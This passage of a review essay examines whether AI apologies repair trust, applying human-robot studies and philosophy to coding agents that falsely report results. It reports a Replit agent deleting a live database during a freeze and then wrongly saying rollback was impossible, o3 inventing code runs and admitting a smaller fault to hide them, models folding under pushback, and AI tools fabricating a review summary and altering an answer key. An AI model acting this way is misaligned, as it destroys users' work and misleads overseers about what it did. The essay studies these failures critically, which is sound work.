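Participants also complained that the empathic apology included unnecessary information (13.72%), and fewer found it patronising, grovelling or falsely emotional. Those who rejected the rote apology said that it failed to acknowledge the error (3.58%) or seemed insincere (3.20%), while 61.39% of those who chose it liked that it was short and direct. These percentages combine all three errors. They also understate objections to the rote apology, which was rejected most often, because participants mostly described what they liked about the apology they chose.

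People who enjoyed chatting with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies, while people who wanted to understand and control a chatbot's behaviour were more likely to choose explanatory ones. Developers probably resemble the second group, though the study did not specifically recruit them.

The design leaves open whether an apology repairs trust. Participants judged someone else's conversation and had lost nothing themselves. They had to choose one of two apologies, so even a participant who thought both were worthless registered a preference. No version omitted the apology, and Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge that some people might have preferred such a version, given how many complained about length. Every apology also came with a successful correction, which may have helped Alice more than the apology did.

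Even the correction is less reassuring than it looks. Alice said "that sounds right" and accepted the new reference without looking it up, and she would have accepted the invented reference on the same basis.

### Whether an apology beats silence

Pareek and colleagues did include a group that received no message. They asked 300 people to classify pictures with help from a simulated AI. Half the participants classified shapes and half classified animals. Some pictures showed familiar things, such as circles or cats, so participants could tell when the AI was wrong. Others showed made-up shapes or rare animals, so participants had to decide whether to believe the AI.

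The AI was right on 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, it apologised, denied making errors, promised to improve, announced that its model had been updated, or said nothing. Its accuracy was the same for everyone, so any difference in trust at the end came from the message.

Trust had fallen by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale during the bad stretch. The table shows the difference between each group's final trust and that of the group that received no message, adjusted for participants' earlier trust. The figures for the apology, promise and denial were calculated by subtraction from the differences Pareek and colleagues report.

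| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| "Model update" | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Only the announcement of a model update did significantly better than silence. Pareek and colleagues call the apology "substantially effective". It did significantly better than the denial, but its lead over silence is small enough to be due to chance. The denial did worse than silence, and that difference could also be due to chance, but participants' comments make it easy to believe that the denial reduced trust. They had watched the AI misidentify simple shapes and common animals. Several called the denial deceptive, and one asked who was to blame if the AI was not.

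Trust ended up higher after the announced model update than it had been before the AI's period of poor accuracy. This is worrying because there was no model or update, only a script and a six-second pause to make the announcement convincing. The AI did become more accurate afterwards, so the message happened to fit what participants saw next. A coding agent cannot retrain itself mid-session, so telling a developer that it had been upgraded would be another fabrication.

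In the same experiment, the odds that a participant accepted the AI's answer about an unfamiliar picture, which they could not check, were about 1.6 times as high if the AI had got the previous, familiar one right. A developer reading a work report may similarly judge the claim "this fixes the memory leak" by whether the list of changed files is correct. This works only if the agent is about equally reliable on claims she can and cannot check.

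Turel and Cui ran two experiments comparing apologies from an AI with apologies from a human expert. According to *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, participants received accurate advice, then one obviously bad piece of advice, and then either an apology or nothing. Some participants estimated weights, which have a correct answer, and others rated attractiveness, which does not.

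Besides asking how confident people were in the advice, Turel and Cui measured how much they used it. The usual formula is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a participant first guesses 60 kg, hears 80 kg from the AI and settles on 70 kg, the weight of advice is 0.5, because the participant moved halfway to the AI's estimate. After an error and an apology, this weight fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI's advice and 0.34 for the human expert's. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence.

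Reliance also fell more for weights than for attractiveness, perhaps because people expect a machine to excel at questions with a correct answer. Whether a test suite passed has a clear correct answer, so developers may be especially unforgiving when an agent gets it wrong.

### Taking the blame or passing it on

An apology can blame the agent itself ("my model misjudged this") or something else ("the data I received was faulty"). Kim and Song tested both in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021), in which 193 people made 40 investment choices with advice from an artificial agent. Trust recovered better after the agent blamed itself if it was human-like, but after it blamed something else if it was machine-like.

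Turel and Cui's results match the part of this finding about machine-like AI. When participants estimated weights, an AI that blamed outside causes regained more reliance than one that blamed itself. They suggest this is because people think an AI's competence is fixed. If so, an AI that admits fault gives people reason to expect more errors, while an outside cause may not recur.

Kim and Song's later *I believe AI can learn from the error or can it not* (2023) tested this idea more directly. Its 150 participants played a similar investment game. Some were led to believe that AI can improve, and others that its abilities are fixed. Those who believed it could improve lost less trust after the failure. Trust recovered most among those who believed the AI's abilities were fixed and heard it blame an outside cause.

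It is unclear which rule applies to a coding agent. It has no face or body, but it writes in the first person and discusses plans with its user. Pareek and colleagues' AI had even less personality and only labelled pictures, yet participants described it as regretful after it apologised. An apology may therefore make a machine seem more human, and so change which kind of apology works best.

Other research favours accepting blame whatever the machine looks like. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, Mahmood and colleagues found that 37 participants thought AI agents were more intelligent, likeable and effective at recovering from errors if the agents apologised sincerely and accepted the blame. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a review of earlier robot experiments, describes an apology that accepts blame as a dependable choice across several types of failure. Mahmood's study was small, though, and measured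 impressions of the agents, which may not predict whether people take their advice.

The difference between the two kinds of blame can be very small. In Turel and Cui's experiments, the AI either blamed itself, with a message that the tool did not yet support certain features of the image, or blamed an outside cause, with a message that the information it had received did not include similar images. Both messages describe an AI that cannot handle the image, and a developer might consider them equally true.

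Records usually show the cause of a coding agent's error, such as whether the test command failed to start or the agent never issued it. According to OwnYourAI's summary, Turel and Cui think deceptive apologies may be permissible in some settings, such as when a navigation aid must keep its user calm in a dangerous situation. Debugging rarely involves such danger, and a developer who believes a false excuse about her test environment may spend hours repairing something that works.

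### Length, timing and tone

Designers also have to decide how much a system should say after a failure. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), participants played a hospital worker who could let a robot deliver medicine on its own or steer it by hand. The robots succeeded on 75% of the deliveries they made alone. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

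Mangalindan and colleagues estimated trust with a hidden Markov model rather than relying on questionnaires. The model assumes that each person is in one of two unobserved states, high or low trust, and infers the state from whether the person hands over the next delivery. It also gives the probability that someone changes state after each event.

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
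|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0.00 |

Long explanations worked best for rebuilding trust that was already low, and denials worked best for keeping people from losing trust. But a successful delivery was twice as likely to rebuild trust as the best message. The long explanations also differed from the short ones in more than length. In one, the robot said that a smudged camera had caused the mistake and that a staff member had since cleaned the lens, so people may have responded to the cleaning rather than to the extra words.

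The numbers are rough because they come from only 16 people, who each completed 60 deliveries. Even if participants had handed every delivery to a robot, there would have been only about 240 failures to divide among four messages. Each delivery also involved a robot with a new name, so participants were judging the fleet rather than forgiving an individual robot.

The scoring raises a more basic problem because it rewarded distrust of the robots. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned 30. With a 75% success rate, an autonomous delivery earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, so the messages that best preserved trust encouraged participants to choose the lower-scoring option.

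The effect of an explanation also depends on when trust is measured. In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help them halfway through. Half of them read only "I'm busy." The others read that the robot first had to help someone evacuate the building. The explanation did little to limit the immediate drop in trust, from 8.11 to 4.26 on a ten-point scale without it and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. The robot came back after 30 seconds and worked normally. By the end of the game, trust had risen to 7.89 among those who had received the explanation, but only to 6.21 among the rest.

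Measuring trust only right after the message would have suggested that the explanation had no effect. On the longer trust questionnaire, however, scores fell almost as much with the explanation (5.79 points) as without it (6.35). The robot also had an unusually good excuse, since it was rescuing someone, whereas an agent that skipped the tests seldom has a reason that makes its conduct look better.

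Trust repair may work best some time after the failure. In a simulated emergency, Paul Robinette and colleagues found in 2015 that more people followed a robot that tried to repair trust during the emergency, when they had to decide whether to follow it, than one that tried right after its mistake. A coding agent could do the equivalent by mentioning its earlier false report in its next work report, when the developer is deciding whether to believe it.

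Tone has received less attention. The construction robot that recovered 44% of the lost trust had the help of a sad face, which a coding agent lacks. Written sympathy can also backfire. In *When customers know it's AI*, an experiment on complaints about food delivery, people considered AI-written replies competent in routine cases. In emotional cases, they reacted badly to the same human-like language, especially after learning that an AI had written it, and they found its empathy inauthentic. Participants who were more familiar with generative AI were more critical, which suggests that empathic apologies may not work well on developers.

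Whether a humorous apology repairs trust better than a standard one is an open question. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to test this on 160 people working with a simulated warehouse robot. They predict that the humorous apology will work better when the robot delivers a box late, and that this advantage will shrink or reverse when it fetches the wrong box. They have no results yet, and their plan doesn't include a group that receives no apology.

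### Why the findings conflict

In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted the robot experiments on apology. Three had found that it repaired trust, three that it did not, and one that it did harm. A 2024 review by Hadassah Harland and colleagues, *AI Apology*, analyses an apology through five elements, as summarised by Ashktorab and colleagues: the offender, the offence, the recipient, the interaction and the outcome. Experiments on apology can differ in all five, which may help explain the mixed results.

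Who receives an apology can alone change whether it works. An OwnYourAI overview of research on AI apologies lists several beliefs that make people more receptive, including a positive attitude towards robots and the idea that AI has conscious experiences. The evidence on personality is mixed. A study that happens to recruit enthusiasts may find that apologies work when a study of sceptics would not.

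The experiments disagree about denial, probably because the offences differed and so did what the recipients knew about them. Denial was the worst message in Pareek and colleagues' experiment and the best at preserving trust in the hospital one. Pareek and colleagues' participants had seen the errors. The hospital participants were told that the robot had received the wrong room information or that nobody had been there to take the delivery, and they could not check. Denial likewise helped in the accountant experiments only while guilt was uncertain. A developer with the transcript open can see the error, but one who never reads transcripts is in the same position as the hospital participants, and a false denial might well work on her. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot really is at fault.

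What counts as an apology varies just as much. Some experiments test a bare "sorry", while others add a cause, a promise or a remedy. *Oops, I Did It Again* concludes from earlier studies that an apology combined with an explanation is among the most effective repairs. Lewicki and colleagues likewise found that apologies with more parts work better. Turel and Cui's simple apology failed, as these findings would suggest.

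Researchers measure different outcomes. Ashktorab and colleagues recorded which reply people preferred, Pareek and colleagues asked how much they trusted the AI, and Mangalindan and colleagues inferred trust from whether people handed over the work. These measures can give different results even within one experiment. In Turel and Cui's weight task, adding a cause to the AI's apology made people use its advice more but had no significant effect on their stated confidence in it.

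## When an apology is performative

A coding agent's apology is performative, in the everyday sense that matters here, if it displays regret without the knowledge, correction or change that would give it substance. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the word in a nearly opposite sense. He called an utterance performative if saying it, in the right circumstances, does something, as when an umpire calls a player out. Every real apology is performative in Austin's sense, because a person who says "I apologize" is apologizing.

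Suppose a developer discovers that an agent reported "all 212 tests pass" without running the tests. The agent might answer, "You're absolutely right, and I am deeply sorry. I betrayed your trust, and there is no excuse for that." This gives her nothing to check, and the tests still haven't run. The agent might instead answer, "I never ran the tests. I have run them now, and 3 of the 212 fail, all in the payments module. Two later changes relied on that code, so I have reverted them." This answer expresses no regret, but she can check every sentence of it.

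### The features of a full apology

In *Just Apologies* (2013), the philosopher Nick Smith argues that how much an apology conveys matters more than whether it counts as an apology. He asks whether the offender explained what she did in enough detail, accepted blame rather than only expressing sympathy, named the principle she broke, promised not to break it again, kept that promise and made amends. He warns that a victim who reads more into an apology than it contains can suffer a second injury. One of his examples is an abusive husband who has no intention of changing but tells his wife he is "sorry that" she is upset.

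Smith calls the weightiest kind of apology a categorical apology. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) lists twelve features of it from his 2008 book. Smith was writing about people, so the last column of the table applies each feature to a coding agent.

| Group | Feature | Could a developer observe it in a coding agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Acknowledges the facts of the case | Yes, by comparing the apology with the transcript |
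| Facts | Names each harm, without hiding large ones behind small ones | Yes, in the same way |
| Facts | Reaches the person harmed | Yes, unless the harm fell on someone outside the session |
| Responsibility | Accepts responsibility | Only as wording |
| Responsibility | Comes from the party to blame | Disputed, since a company trained and sold the agent |
| Responsibility | Identifies the principle broken | Yes ("I should report only tests I ran") |
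| Responsibility | Shares that principle with the victim | Only indirectly, through later conduct |
| Responsibility | Treats the victim as a moral agent | Only as wording |
| Reform | Commits to reform and redress | Redress at once, reform only in later work |
| Feeling | Conveys unconditional regret | Only as wording |
| Feeling | Has sincere intentions | No |
| Feeling | Has fitting emotions, such as guilt and sympathy | No |

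The parts of an apology that an agent can visibly get right are mostly the facts and the redress. It can easily produce the wording for nearly everything else, so the wording is poor evidence. Smith also sets a very high standard for reform, since a person who apologises fully will spend a lifetime resisting chances to offend again, and a coding session is too short for an agent to meet that standard.

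One of Smith's tests, whether the offender resists passing the offence off as an accident, suits agents badly. It makes sense for a person who meant to do harm, but when an agent writes "I deliberately lied to you", nothing in the transcript can support that claim about its intentions. That wording sounds more contrite than "I reported a result I didn't have" and is probably less accurate.

People seem to notice some hollow apologies and miss others. Smith describes an experiment by the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt on settlement offers. Without an apology, 52% of respondents leaned towards accepting the offer. A full apology that accepted responsibility raised this to 73%, but a partial apology lowered it to 35%, with another 40% unsure. In that experiment, a partial apology seems to have been worse than none. But Smith also cites a 2009 study from Nottingham of apologies that customers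 should have recognised as insincere, since they came from people whose job was to say sorry. After an electronic apology, 45% of customers withdrew their complaints, compared with 23% of those offered cash to do so. A business that acted on the Nottingham result would apologise constantly and fix little, and a model whose training rewards it for satisfying users might do the same.

### The argument that chatbots cannot apologise

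Magnus and colleagues go further than calling chatbots' apologies hollow. They argue that chatbots built on language models cannot apologise at all, and that even an elaborate reply is at most a rote apology, like the recording that apologises to callers on hold. Their argument has five steps:

1. Sincerely asserting something requires believing it and intending to communicate it, and chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions.
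2. Apologising takes more than assertion, because it is an act that requires a certain agency and social standing.
3. An apology has first-person content. The speaker has to hold the attitude that *I* did this, and chatbots have no such attitudes.
4. Apologies repair relationships between parties who recognise each other as accountable and able to change on purpose, and chatbots are not moral agents of this kind.
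5. Treating a chatbot's output as a make-believe apology doesn't help, because the pretence has no use beyond itself.

If you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that the speaker is angry, not that you are. A chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of people writing "I", and repeating their sentences does not give it beliefs about itself.

The step about moral agency depends on the idea that accepting an apology means treating the offender as answerable for the past and able to make a credible commitment about the future. According to Magnus and colleagues, chatbots can't make plans or sustain long relationships, and many keep nothing from one conversation to the next. Even if a chatbot performed better after apologising, this would not show that the apology had expressed a decision to improve. Chatbots also tend to apologise to anyone who complains, even when the complaint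 is baseless. A person who did that might be trying to smooth things over, but nobody would call the apologies sincere.

The philosopher Fintan Mallory, drawing on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, suggests that people treat a chatbot's statements as assertions in a useful kind of pretence. If a friend tells you to look just above Orion's belt, the pretence directs you to the right stars without either of you believing there is a hunter in the sky. Similarly, a developer can treat "the build fails on Windows" as a claim by someone who knows, and go and look at the build. Magnus and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument, but they object that pretending a chatbot is sorry directs the user to nothing except the imaginary sorry chatbot. They compare this pretence to a child's game in which the couch is a fire engine.

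The paper's subtitle, *Beyond bullshit*, refers to Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. An apology could reasonably count as bullshit if it is made with indifference to the record of what happened. The term doesn't fit exactly, because an apology can be sincere or insincere but not true or false. But Magnus and colleagues note that reconciliation requires both sides to agree on what happened, so an apology reflects a record that may be accurate or inaccurate. For a coding agent, part of that record is a log that anyone can read.

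### Objections

Magnus and colleagues know of no scholar who has defended the view that chatbots can really apologise. Several steps in their argument can still be challenged.

Magnus and colleagues argue that an AI's apology can mislead users because, in the heat of the conversation, they respond as if it were real. One objection is that an apology is a tool for repairing relationships, so one that repairs them is perhaps real enough. A well-known theory in human-computer interaction holds that people respond to computers as social actors, and Ashktorab and colleagues found that users tend to prefer apologies with some explanation or empathy to a bare "I'm sorry". Magnus and colleagues still seem right, because an apology can repair a relationship without being real.

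Another objection is that models may have something like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues cite Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have states at least somewhat like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues are less convinced, and answer that beliefs about the world would still not be attitudes about oneself. That answer is weaker for coding agents than for the chatbots in their examples, which date from 2023 and 2024. Xu and colleagues found that coding agents can usually answer questions about their own work correctly. An agent that can reliably tell what it did and didn't do has part of what a first-person report needs, though this is not evidence of remorse.

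The point about memory also applies less than it once did. Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that better chatbots can use earlier conversations, and many coding agents now read saved notes at the start of a session. Researchers can measure whether agents that apologise then change their behaviour.

The most practical reply is that a developer can judge whether an agent got the facts right, repaired the damage and behaved differently next time without deciding whether it felt anything. Magnus and colleagues allow for much of this. They suggest that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors, apologise more for graver mistakes, and decline to apologise when it has done nothing wrong. Users could then learn something about the world from its apologies, and pretending that they were real would be useful. So the case against make-believe apologies depends on how chatbots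 currently behave, unlike the case against their having real remorse.

It also follows that the valuable part of an agent's apology is its statements about the work, not the regret. Even on the strictest view, a developer may treat those statements as claims and check them. Magnus and colleagues mention a more drastic design, in which chatbots never use the first person. An agent would then write "The tests did not run", which implies no remorse but also hides who was supposed to run them.

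### Replit's confession

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. Before the deletion, Lemkin had complained that the agent was covering up bugs with "fake data, fake reports" and had lied about a unit test, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*.

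When Lemkin questioned the agent, it confessed at length. It wrote that it had "panicked" and "violated your explicit trust and instructions", according to Tom's Hardware. It also wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." When asked how serious this was, it rated the severity 95 out of 100.

The agent also told Lemkin that the data was gone. By his account in ITPro, it said that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as reversing "any database changes".

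By Smith's criteria, the confession expressed plenty of responsibility and feeling but denied that redress was possible. The agent correctly described the deletion and the broken instruction, but Lemkin most needed to know whether the data could be recovered, and the agent wrongly said it could not. If he had believed the whole confession, he might have lost the data for good, and the false statement would have done more lasting damage than the deletion.

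The claim about the rollback looks like a confident fabrication, because the agent stated it as a finding about the state of the database. Fortune reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either made it up or not known about the recovery options. The published accounts rest largely on his posts and don't show whether the agent had looked at anything first. "Panicked" is also doubtful, because it attributes a human motive to the agent that no log entry could confirm. The severity score isn't based on a defined scale.

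People usually believe damaging admissions because few of us exaggerate our own guilt. This reasoning is unreliable for a language model, which loses nothing by accusing itself. After several accurate admissions, the false statement "I destroyed all the versions" sounded like another accurate one.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also responded, writing that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. His posts were less anguished than the agent's confession but met more of Smith's criteria, since Replit had the standing to take the blame and the means to change something. Smith warns that group apologies can let individual wrongdoers obscure their own part. An agent's confession can similarly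 obscure the company's part. The phrase "A catastrophic failure on my part" draws attention to the program rather than to the better question of why it could delete a live database during a freeze.

An overwrought apology can still be useful. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files while using Google's Gemini command-line tool. "I have failed you completely and catastrophically," the tool wrote, as quoted by ITPro, and it admitted to "gross incompetence". But it also said that its command to create a folder had probably failed silently, and that it had misread the later commands to move files as successful. Gupta could test that explanation. The self-abasement added nothing to the explanation, but it didn't make it less useful.

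### Admitting to a smaller fault

Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's account and found out it was wrong. Challenges do not always work so well. In April 2025, Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some and defended the claim when users doubted it. In one conversation, it gave the user a large number and said it had used a Python program to generate the number and check that it was prime. When the user objected that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error. When the user asked for the real one, the model said it had closed the program and lost the number. In another conversation, it said it had done its calculations on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

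The model had no laptop and had run no program. It admitted to a copying error, which helped hide the much larger falsehood that it had run a test at all. This kind of apology fails Smith's list, which requires the offender to name each wrong and not let a small one stand in for a large one. It is also harder to detect than a flat denial, because a developer who hears an admission is likely to think she now knows the whole truth.

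Transluce suggested several possible causes. One was that the model's private reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in its context, so it made up a plausible answer when a user asked how it had obtained a number. A coding agent has less justification for inventing an excuse about a test run, because it normally still has the record.

### Apologising when the user is wrong

Models also apologise for errors they did not make. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 210 questions about subjects such as law, health and history. They then challenged each answer, whether or not it was correct, with scripted objections ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". About 96% of the answers to the factual questions were correct.

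The models apologised in 32.7% of their 32,340 replies. The rate was 22.5% after mild challenges and 42.4% after strong ones, although the strong challenges made the same criticism in harsher words. An apology was a weak sign that the model had changed its position. The models softened, dropped or replaced their claim in 41% of replies with an apology, compared with 32% of replies without one, so most replies with an apology (58.7%) left the original claim intact.

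In many of these replies, the model was right to keep its correct answer, and its only mistake was apologizing for an error it had not made. Alnasser and colleagues also see a danger that a user will mistake the apology for a correction and accept an answer the model never reconsidered. The share of replies that abandoned the original claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model, and differences between models did not simply follow capability.

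The labels, which an AI judge assigned, are imperfect. The judge agreed with a human annotator on what had happened to the claim only 71% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other (69%). Whether a reply contained an apology was much easier to judge, with 97% agreement in both comparisons.

*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested sixty models and recorded whether each one "held and apologized" or "folded and apologized" when a user pushed. Apologising while holding firm had almost no correlation with a model's general capability (0.02), and apologising while folding had only a weak one (−0.17), so more capable models will not necessarily become more selective about when they apologise.

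When a model gives way to an objection, it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Aamir (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found that pushback made two small models abandon 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers for wrong ones. The same pushback fixed only about 13% of wrong answers. At those rates, objecting to every answer would make the models less accurate overall if more than about one in four of their original answers were right.

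Larger models working as agents also change their answers under pushback, though less often. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), users' false claims led models to reverse correct judgements in 13% to 27.5% of trials. Just asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers.

A developer might overlook a test run in a long log and tell the agent that it never ran the tests. If the agent replies, "You're right, I apologise, I should have run them", it is confidently presenting a fabrication about its own work, which its transcript contradicts. The developer also loses trust in a true report without learning that it was true.

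Pushing back on an agent's report is a poor way to test it, because an accusation gives the agent something to concede. A neutral request for the exact command and its output avoids this problem.

### Whether a model can explain its own error

A confession usually includes a reason for what happened, and models will supply reasons even for events that never took place. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes asking ChatGPT to revisit a conversation in which it had supposedly urged a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive. ChatGPT apologised for the advice, though it had never given it.

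An articulate diagnosis of a real error is not good evidence of sound judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness with their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and several models confidently assigned it to an adult. Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the models to explain their choices.

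DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model. It mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. In the basic version of the task, it was also the least accurate model and the most confident. It got 23% of its matches right, when guessing would have got a third right, and its confidence averaged 88%. Claude Fable 5 got 94% of its matches right with an average confidence of 67%, and it mentioned stereotyping in 18 of its 96 explanations.

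Three short texts on one topic are too few to show how common this is. Each session was also separate, so DeepSeek had no chance to apply its own diagnosis, and models that make fewer mistakes have fewer to acknowledge. Lee's narrower conclusion, that a fluent account of an error is better read as plausible text than as a record of the process that caused it, seems sound. AI tools that Lee used for coding and analysis during the study also fabricated a code-review summary and silently altered an answer key, and human checking caught both.

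A coding agent's transcript records what the agent did, but not why it wrote "all tests pass". The developer can confirm "I did not run the tests" in a minute, but "I was rushing to finish" may be an invention, however reasonable it sounds. Asking the model to explain its error in an apology encourages it to supply a cause whether or not the record contains one, so an honest agent will sometimes have to say that it doesn't know why it made the false report.

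Training can make confessions more accurate. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced an experimental method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. These confessions are closer to an incident report than to an apology. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives the results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of hallucination:

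| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, far better than o3, which invented a laptop. But about 22% of its confessions were to hallucinations that had not occurred. Developers then spend time searching for faults that don't exist.

The method also can't reveal errors that the model does not recognise, such as mistaking yesterday's test run for today's.

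## Promises, repeated failures and later conduct

Even after an accurate confession, the developer doesn't know whether she can trust the agent's next report. The agent may respond with a promise, such as "From now on I'll only report tests I have actually run." Unlike an apology, which she can check against the transcript immediately, a promise can only be tested against reports the agent has not yet written. If the next report is false, the promise is false too, and she has caught the agent in two false statements instead of one.

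Researchers don't always separate promises from apologies. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists a promise that the failure will not happen again as one possible part of an apology. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) distinguishes them in theory, describing apologies as encouraging people to forgive and promises as encouraging them to forget, because a promise shifts attention from past to future conduct. That shift is of doubtful benefit to a developer, whose best evidence about an agent's next report is how accurate its earlier ones were.

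One false report can show that an agent has broken a promise to do better, but confirming that it has kept the promise takes much longer. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of work reports. At that rate, an agent that hadn't improved would still write seven accurate reports in a row about 4% of the time, so a run of seven would be fairly good evidence of improvement. Transluce's study found severe overselling in only 1.8% of sessions, so a developer would need about 165 sessions without it for similarly strong evidence. She would also have to check every report. The real numbers are probably higher, because this calculation treats reports as independent, while Tang and colleagues found that problems tend to recur from one session to the next.

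### Three wrong boxes out of ten

Esterwood and Lionel Robert have run several experiments on repeated failures in a simulated warehouse. A robot picks ten boxes, and the participant compares each box's serial number with the one on a monitor. The robot picks the wrong box on its third, sixth and ninth attempts. After each mistake, it either gives the same kind of message or stays silent. The apology is "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time", and the promise is "I'll do better next time and get the right box."

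The robot keeps its promise in the literal sense, since the next two boxes are correct. It then fails again and repeats the promise in the same words.

In a 2022 experiment, Esterwood and Robert assigned 20 people to each of five conditions, in which a robot responded to its mistakes with an apology, a denial, an explanation, a promise or silence. They measured trust just before and just after each wrong box. When the robot stayed silent, trust fell by 1.08, 0.93 and 1.00 points more after the three mistakes than after correct boxes at the same moments, so the third failure did about as much damage as the first.

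| Wrong box | Did the choice of message affect the loss of trust? | Did its effect depend on people's attitude to robots? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Not significantly (p = 0.06) | No (p = 0.69) |
| Second | No (p = 0.30) | Yes (p = 0.03) |
| Third | No (p = 0.77) | No (p = 0.98) |

After the second mistake, promises limited the loss of trust among people who liked the idea of working with robots, but may have been the least effective response among people who did not. Esterwood and Robert propose that enthusiasts want to keep their good opinion of the robot, and a promise gives them a reason to. If this applies to coding agents, promises would work best on developers who are already inclined to trust too much.

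The result is fragile, because it comes from small groups and appears after only one of the three mistakes. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) reports a larger experiment with the same task, which gives no sign that the messages work differently after the second mistake. The experiment assigned 80 people to each of five conditions: an apology, a denial, a promise, silence, or a robot that made no mistakes. Participants lost slightly less trust after the second mistake than after the first (p = 0.02), but allowing the effect of each message to vary between mistakes did not significantly improve the statistical model (p = 0.29). The data may be noisy, since the researchers had to replace 296 people who failed attention checks to get 400 who passed.

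Before the task, participants in this experiment also rated how far they thought the robot could have conscious experiences, such as emotions or pain. Apologies worked better on people who gave higher ratings. Each extra point went with a change in trust that was 0.44 points more favourable after an apology, compared with 0.32 after a denial, 0.15 after silence and −0.01 after a promise. Only the figures for apologies and denials differed significantly from zero, so there was no clear sign that belief in the robot's feelings affected how well a promise worked.

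Esterwood and Robert had expected the effect of promises to depend on a different belief, that the robot could plan and control its own actions, but they found no evidence of this either. People may hear a robot's promise as a stock phrase whatever they think of its mind.

*Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), by the same researchers, measured what people thought of the robot's ability, integrity and benevolence after repeated failures. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its perceived benevolence equally well, but none restored its perceived ability or integrity. Denials did worst overall. A developer who reacted the same way would believe that the agent means well but still doubt its reports.

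This experiment with 240 participants can't establish that three failures are the limit, although Robert says in a news article about it that it supports the adage "three strikes and you're out" (University of Michigan School of Information, *Robot*, 2023). As Esterwood acknowledges, it measured trustworthiness only once, so perceptions might have been just as hard to restore after one or two failures. The low ratings for ability were also fair, because the robot picked the wrong box three times in ten. A message that convinced people it was good at the task would have misled them.

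Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 robot studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared attempts at trust repair with no attempt. The attempts had a statistically significant effect, but Esterwood told Hindi that it was "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, 2025). Apologies and explanations worked best, ahead of promises.

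### The cost of a broken promise

The warehouse experiments compared promises with other messages but did not isolate the effect of breaking a promise. *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating it, in an online study of a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its non-verbal signals. The robot apologised, and in some versions it added a warning or a promise. Trust fell significantly further when the robot broke a promise than when it had given a general apology.

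*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* reports that the same study also found a broken promise did more harm than no response. Nesset and colleagues' abstract reports only the comparison with an apology, so that finding is safer to rely on. The failure in their study resembles a false work report in one respect, because the robot gave two conflicting signals, much as a report can conflict with the transcript.

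Other studies found that promises help. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), a promise to do better, a justification and a denial each repaired trust in a robot during a game. *Oops, I Did It Again* cites research by Karli and colleagues in which a promise raised trust more than an explanation did. Esterwood and Robert review work by Wang and colleagues, who found that a promise repaired trust only when the robot also explained its failure.

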